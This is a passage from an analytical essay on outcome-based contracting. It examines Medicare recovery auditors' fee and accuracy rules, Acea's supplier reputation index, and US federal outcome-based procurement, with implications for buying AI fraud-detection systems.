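Losing record requests is a penalty because auditors earn little without them. In fiscal 2022, 99 percent of the money they corrected came from reviews of medical records. Suppose an auditor makes 20,000 findings a year at an average fee of $300, and CMS cuts its requests by a tenth because its accuracy is 94 percent, one point below the 95 percent minimum. The auditor loses about $600,000 in fees for 200 excess mistakes, or $3,000 for each. The example's figures are invented, since CMS does not state the size of the cut. An auditor with 98 percent accuracy, however, could make another 600 mistakes before it faced a cut.

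CMS now holds an auditor's fee through the first two levels of appeal, so it is less likely to have to write off repayments it is owed, as HMRC did when it settled with Concentrix. The delay doesn't change what the auditor ultimately earns, because auditors already had to refund fees for overturned findings.

| Fiscal year | Improper payments corrected | Accuracy in random checks | Appeals that providers won |
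|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $3.75 billion | – | 18% of appealed claims |
| 2015 | $441 million | – | – |
| 2016 | $474 million | 91% or higher | 42% of decisions, all levels |
| 2022 | $507 million | 97–99% | 45% of first-level decisions, including partial wins |

The amount corrected fell by 88 percent between fiscal 2013 and 2015, but the new terms are probably not the main reason. The accuracy limits took effect only in the eighth month of fiscal 2015, and the delayed fee began in October 2016. CMS had also changed its rules on paying for hospital admissions in 2013, and auditors did not review whether patients admitted in fiscal 2016 should have been admitted. The work shrank again after the delayed fee began. Auditors had corrected 380,000 claims in fiscal 2016, whereas RACmonitor's *RAC Review Reveals Glaring Shortcomings* cites CMS data showing about 35,000 denials in 2019, although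 the two counts may not cover the same types of review. The delayed fee may have discouraged auditors, but the simultaneous change to new contracts could also have slowed them down. The stricter terms evidently did not drive companies away for good, because the work had picked up by fiscal 2022, when auditors corrected 228,000 claims, worth more in total than those of 2016. CMS's *Medicare and Medicaid Integrity Programs for Fiscal Year (FY) 2024* (2025) reports that auditors identified $487 million in overpayments and recovered $382 million in fiscal 2024.

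Accuracy seems to have improved. Every month, a separate contractor checks a random sample of each auditor's findings. The lowest auditor's score was at least 91 percent in the 2016 report and 96.8 percent in fiscal 2022, according to CMS's *Appendices*. The limits were meant to raise accuracy, but the 2016 scores already cover a period after they took effect, so the scores don't allow a clean comparison with the old terms. CMS also had its claims processors start checking auditors' methods in advance, which would have raised accuracy under any payment formula.

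A 3 percent error rate would mean about 6,300 mistakes among the 209,000 overpayment findings on which CMS collected money in fiscal 2022, but providers won some 24,000 first-level appeals that year, at least in part. Some of these appeals concerned older findings. CMS also points out that providers often send new documents or correct a billing code on appeal, in which case the auditor was right about the claim as it first stood. The 10 percent limit excludes claims that auditors denied for lack of documents and claims that providers corrected, so the raw appeal figures don't show whether auditors met it.

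Those exclusions are fair to the auditors, but they make missing paperwork relatively safe to pursue. An auditor that loses such a case on appeal forfeits its fee, but its record doesn't suffer. These cases are also common. MedPAC reports that missing or insufficient documents account for 68 percent of improper payments in traditional Medicare.

The figures also don't show that auditors got worse after 2013. The 2016 rate of 42 percent leaves out appeals that officials dismissed, and including them would lower it to 16 percent. HFMA's *RAC Recoveries Increase, as Problems Persist* (2018) reports that the overturn rate for hospital claims rose from 22 percent in 2015 to 38 percent in 2016, but many of those decisions could have concerned audits done under the old terms.

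The programme also pays auditors fees when they find that Medicare paid a provider too little, an older feature that deserves copying. In fiscal 2016, underpayments made up $69 million of the $474 million corrected. HMRC paid Concentrix only for savings, and WISeR pays only for refusals. A benefits agency could easily pay for finding both kinds of error, since SNAP's error rate already counts underpayments.

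### A supplier's record as part of its next bid

Fees and penalties act within a single contract. Acea, a utility that supplies power and water in and around Rome, tried to influence its suppliers through their chances of winning the next contract. Decarolis, Spagnolo and Pacini (2016) helped design this experiment and studied its results in *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes*.

In 2007, Acea's inspectors began scoring the contractors who maintained its electricity grid on 136 measures of safety and quality. A few months later, Acea announced that it would combine the scores into a "reputation index" and use it to award future contracts. Price would count for 75 percent of a bid's score and the index for 25 percent.

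Before the announcement, contractors complied with about 25 percent of the items that inspectors checked. Compliance passed 80 percent before Acea held its first auction under the new rule, and later settled at around 90 percent. Nearly every contractor improved. The reward for complying was substantial. Slides by Andreyanov and colleagues on a later version of the study give the score as a weighted sum of the price discount and the index. If both run from 0 to 100, raising the index from 25 to 90 is worth as much as 22 more points of discount.

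Acea's prices showed no significant overall change after the announcement, compared with what other Italian buyers paid for similar work. They fell at first, as contractors competed for jobs on which they could earn a score, and rose once most contractors had good records. The later version of the paper, *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues, 2023), adds that prices fell below their original level when the new auctions began. The researchers estimate that the switch to these auctions cut the winner's profit by about 12 percent, on top of what contractors had spent on complying.

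Blackouts, which inspectors did not score, also declined relative to those of other Italian distributors, while Acea's water service, which was outside the experiment, did not improve. The contractors were therefore doing more than pleasing the inspectors, although they improved most on the items that carried the most weight, mainly worksite safety, and on those that were cheap to fix. AI tenders have not yet produced comparable field evidence for the effect of points.

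Acea ran 36 of the new auctions in about a year, then dropped them. Its lawyers feared the auctions breached European procurement rules, and Andreyanov and colleagues also describe strong opposition from bidders. Acea went back to awarding contracts on price alone but kept the inspections and gave inspectors the power to block payment for major violations. Compliance stayed high for a decade, so the long-run result is better evidence for combining inspections with the power to block payment than for the index.

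Andreyanov and colleagues caution that such a rating system suits only buyers who hold many auctions for similar contracts, and a benefits agency might buy one fraud model in five years. Agencies could share records instead, as the US government does with the recovery auditors. The auditors' accuracy results go into a performance rating that every federal agency can see and that counts in later contract awards. For AI vendors, the shared record would have to contain error rates that buyers had measured themselves, and a new company would need some way to compete without a record.

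### Dividing the work, hiding the measures and limiting the fee

An agency can limit the vendor's role to selecting cases, have its own caseworkers decide them, and pay the vendor only when they confirm an error. The vendor may still send far too many cases, because the agency pays for the reviews. If the vendor earns $100 per confirmed error and spends $10 processing each case, it profits on average from sending any case with more than a 10 percent chance of containing an error. Charging the vendor $50 per review raises that threshold to 60 percent.

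Medicare has tried a partial version of this separation. The law bars claims processors from also serving as recovery auditors. CMS approves each type of review, and the auditor decides the individual claims. A claims processor collects the money and hears the first appeal, and another company checks accuracy. HMRC separated the work less with Concentrix, which decided cases and, for most of the contract, reviewed its own decisions. Separation also protects claimants less when the deciding body is under pressure to save money.

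Hiding the measures makes them harder to game, but a vendor cannot respond to a target it doesn't know exists. Acea's contractors complied with only a quarter of the items while they did not know that the scores would count. A buyer could instead publish all its measures and randomly choose which ones will affect payment. If it draws two out of ten each quarter, every measure has a one-in-five chance of counting, and the vendor cannot safely neglect any. Acea used rotation and random draws in its inspections to guard against corruption, but it kept the weights fixed. Randomly rotating the measures that determine payment appears to be untested for AI systems.

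A cap on total commission helps if it covers fewer cases than there are real errors. Suppose 1,000 payments are wrong. If the agency pays for at most 700 errors, the vendor has an incentive to send the cases it is surest of, whereas a cap of 2,000 would allow 1,000 wrong flags. Capping the commission rate is more common. Federal rules limit the rate that states pay the auditors of Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, but Colorado, Hawaii and West Virginia have exceptions, and CMS describes higher fees as a way to attract contractors.

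Payment terms can also become too unattractive for any contractor to accept. CMS has authority to use recovery auditors in Medicare Advantage, but the companies did not find the commission worthwhile, partly because they would earn a fee on only a narrow range of errors and appeals had no time limit. CMS gave the work to contractors outside the recovery audit program instead.

Short contracts put pressure on a vendor only if the buyer can hire someone else. CMS divides recovery auditing into regions, which lets it compare companies and move work between them. Four companies held the regions in fiscal 2016. By fiscal 2022, Performant and Cotiviti held all five regions, so a threat to replace either would have been much less convincing.

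### The American push to pay for outcomes

The US government now wants more of its contracts to pay for results. New guidance on federal procurement promotes outcome-based contracting, in which buyer and vendor agree on a result and adjust the work as they learn how to achieve it. A recent executive order also favours fixed-price, performance-based contracts over contracts that reimburse vendors' costs, according to Akin's *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, And Performance In Federal Contracting* (2026).

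Advocates can point to expensive failures of the usual approach. The Federation of American Scientists' *Outcome-Based Contracting Reorients Government IT Acquisition Around Public Value and Mission Results* describes a telephone system that the Social Security Administration ordered from Verizon in 2020, using a long, detailed technical specification. The system went live in December 2023 with long waits and dropped calls, and the agency abandoned it within a year. The project cost over $160 million, and the agency still paid Verizon the rest of the $125 million contract. The agency's inspector general found that the contract had too few performance standards and incentives to make Verizon fix the problems. Mondaq's *Federal Procurement Achieving the Administration's Goals to Enact Outcome-Based Contracting* complains more generally that an agency often "checks the box", pays the invoice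 and moves on.

The same case shows that an outcome measure can easily mislead. Reported waits were shorter under the agency's replacement system, but some of the reported gains left out the time people spent waiting for a callback.

The Federation of American Scientists gives the example of a call-centre contract that aims to cut the time it takes to resolve a problem by 30 percent. Suppose 80 of every 100 calls take 10 minutes and the other 20 take an hour, for an average of 20 minutes. A vendor that disconnected 14 of the 20 difficult callers would lower the average to about 13.5 minutes and beat the target. The federation also suggests tracking supporting measures, such as how many problems are resolved on the first call, but these may not capture disconnected callers either unless the contract counts dropped calls.

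The paper's main safeguard is to keep the broad aim stable while letting the agency revise the detailed measures. A government official, the "product owner", would set priorities, and the agency would fund each new stage only if the last one had produced results. These ideas are sensible, and revisable measures would let a buyer fix a bad formula without renegotiating the contract. But the ideas work only if the buyer notices the problem and acts on it, which New York did not do when it renewed its ShotSpotter contract. The paper proposes neither control groups nor penalties for harm that the measures leave out.

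Finkenstadt and Cummins (2026), in *Outcome-Based Contracting in U.S. Government*, are more cautious. They want agencies to settle on a strategy before writing outcomes into contracts, and they list requirements, data, trust, governance and oversight as conditions for success. They recommend low-risk pilots that use option periods, which are extensions the agency can decline. Washington Technology's article on their report, *Outcome-based strategies must come before outcome-based contracts* (2026), also emphasizes putting strategy first. Their evidence comes from a literature review, a survey, focus groups with 34 procurement leaders and a meeting of 62 executives. The participants are well placed to identify obstacles to such contracts, but their views can't establish that the contracts produce better results.

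Staged funding has the best support of these proposals because it resembles what worked at Acea, where contractors improved once their record affected their future income. The Social Security Administration also used stages the second time, trying Amazon's call-centre software at one site in Pennsylvania before expanding it. A benefits agency could do the same with an AI system and choose the pilot offices at random. The offices still waiting would serve as a control group, so the agency could see how many errors the vendor had prevented before deciding what to pay for the rest of the rollout.
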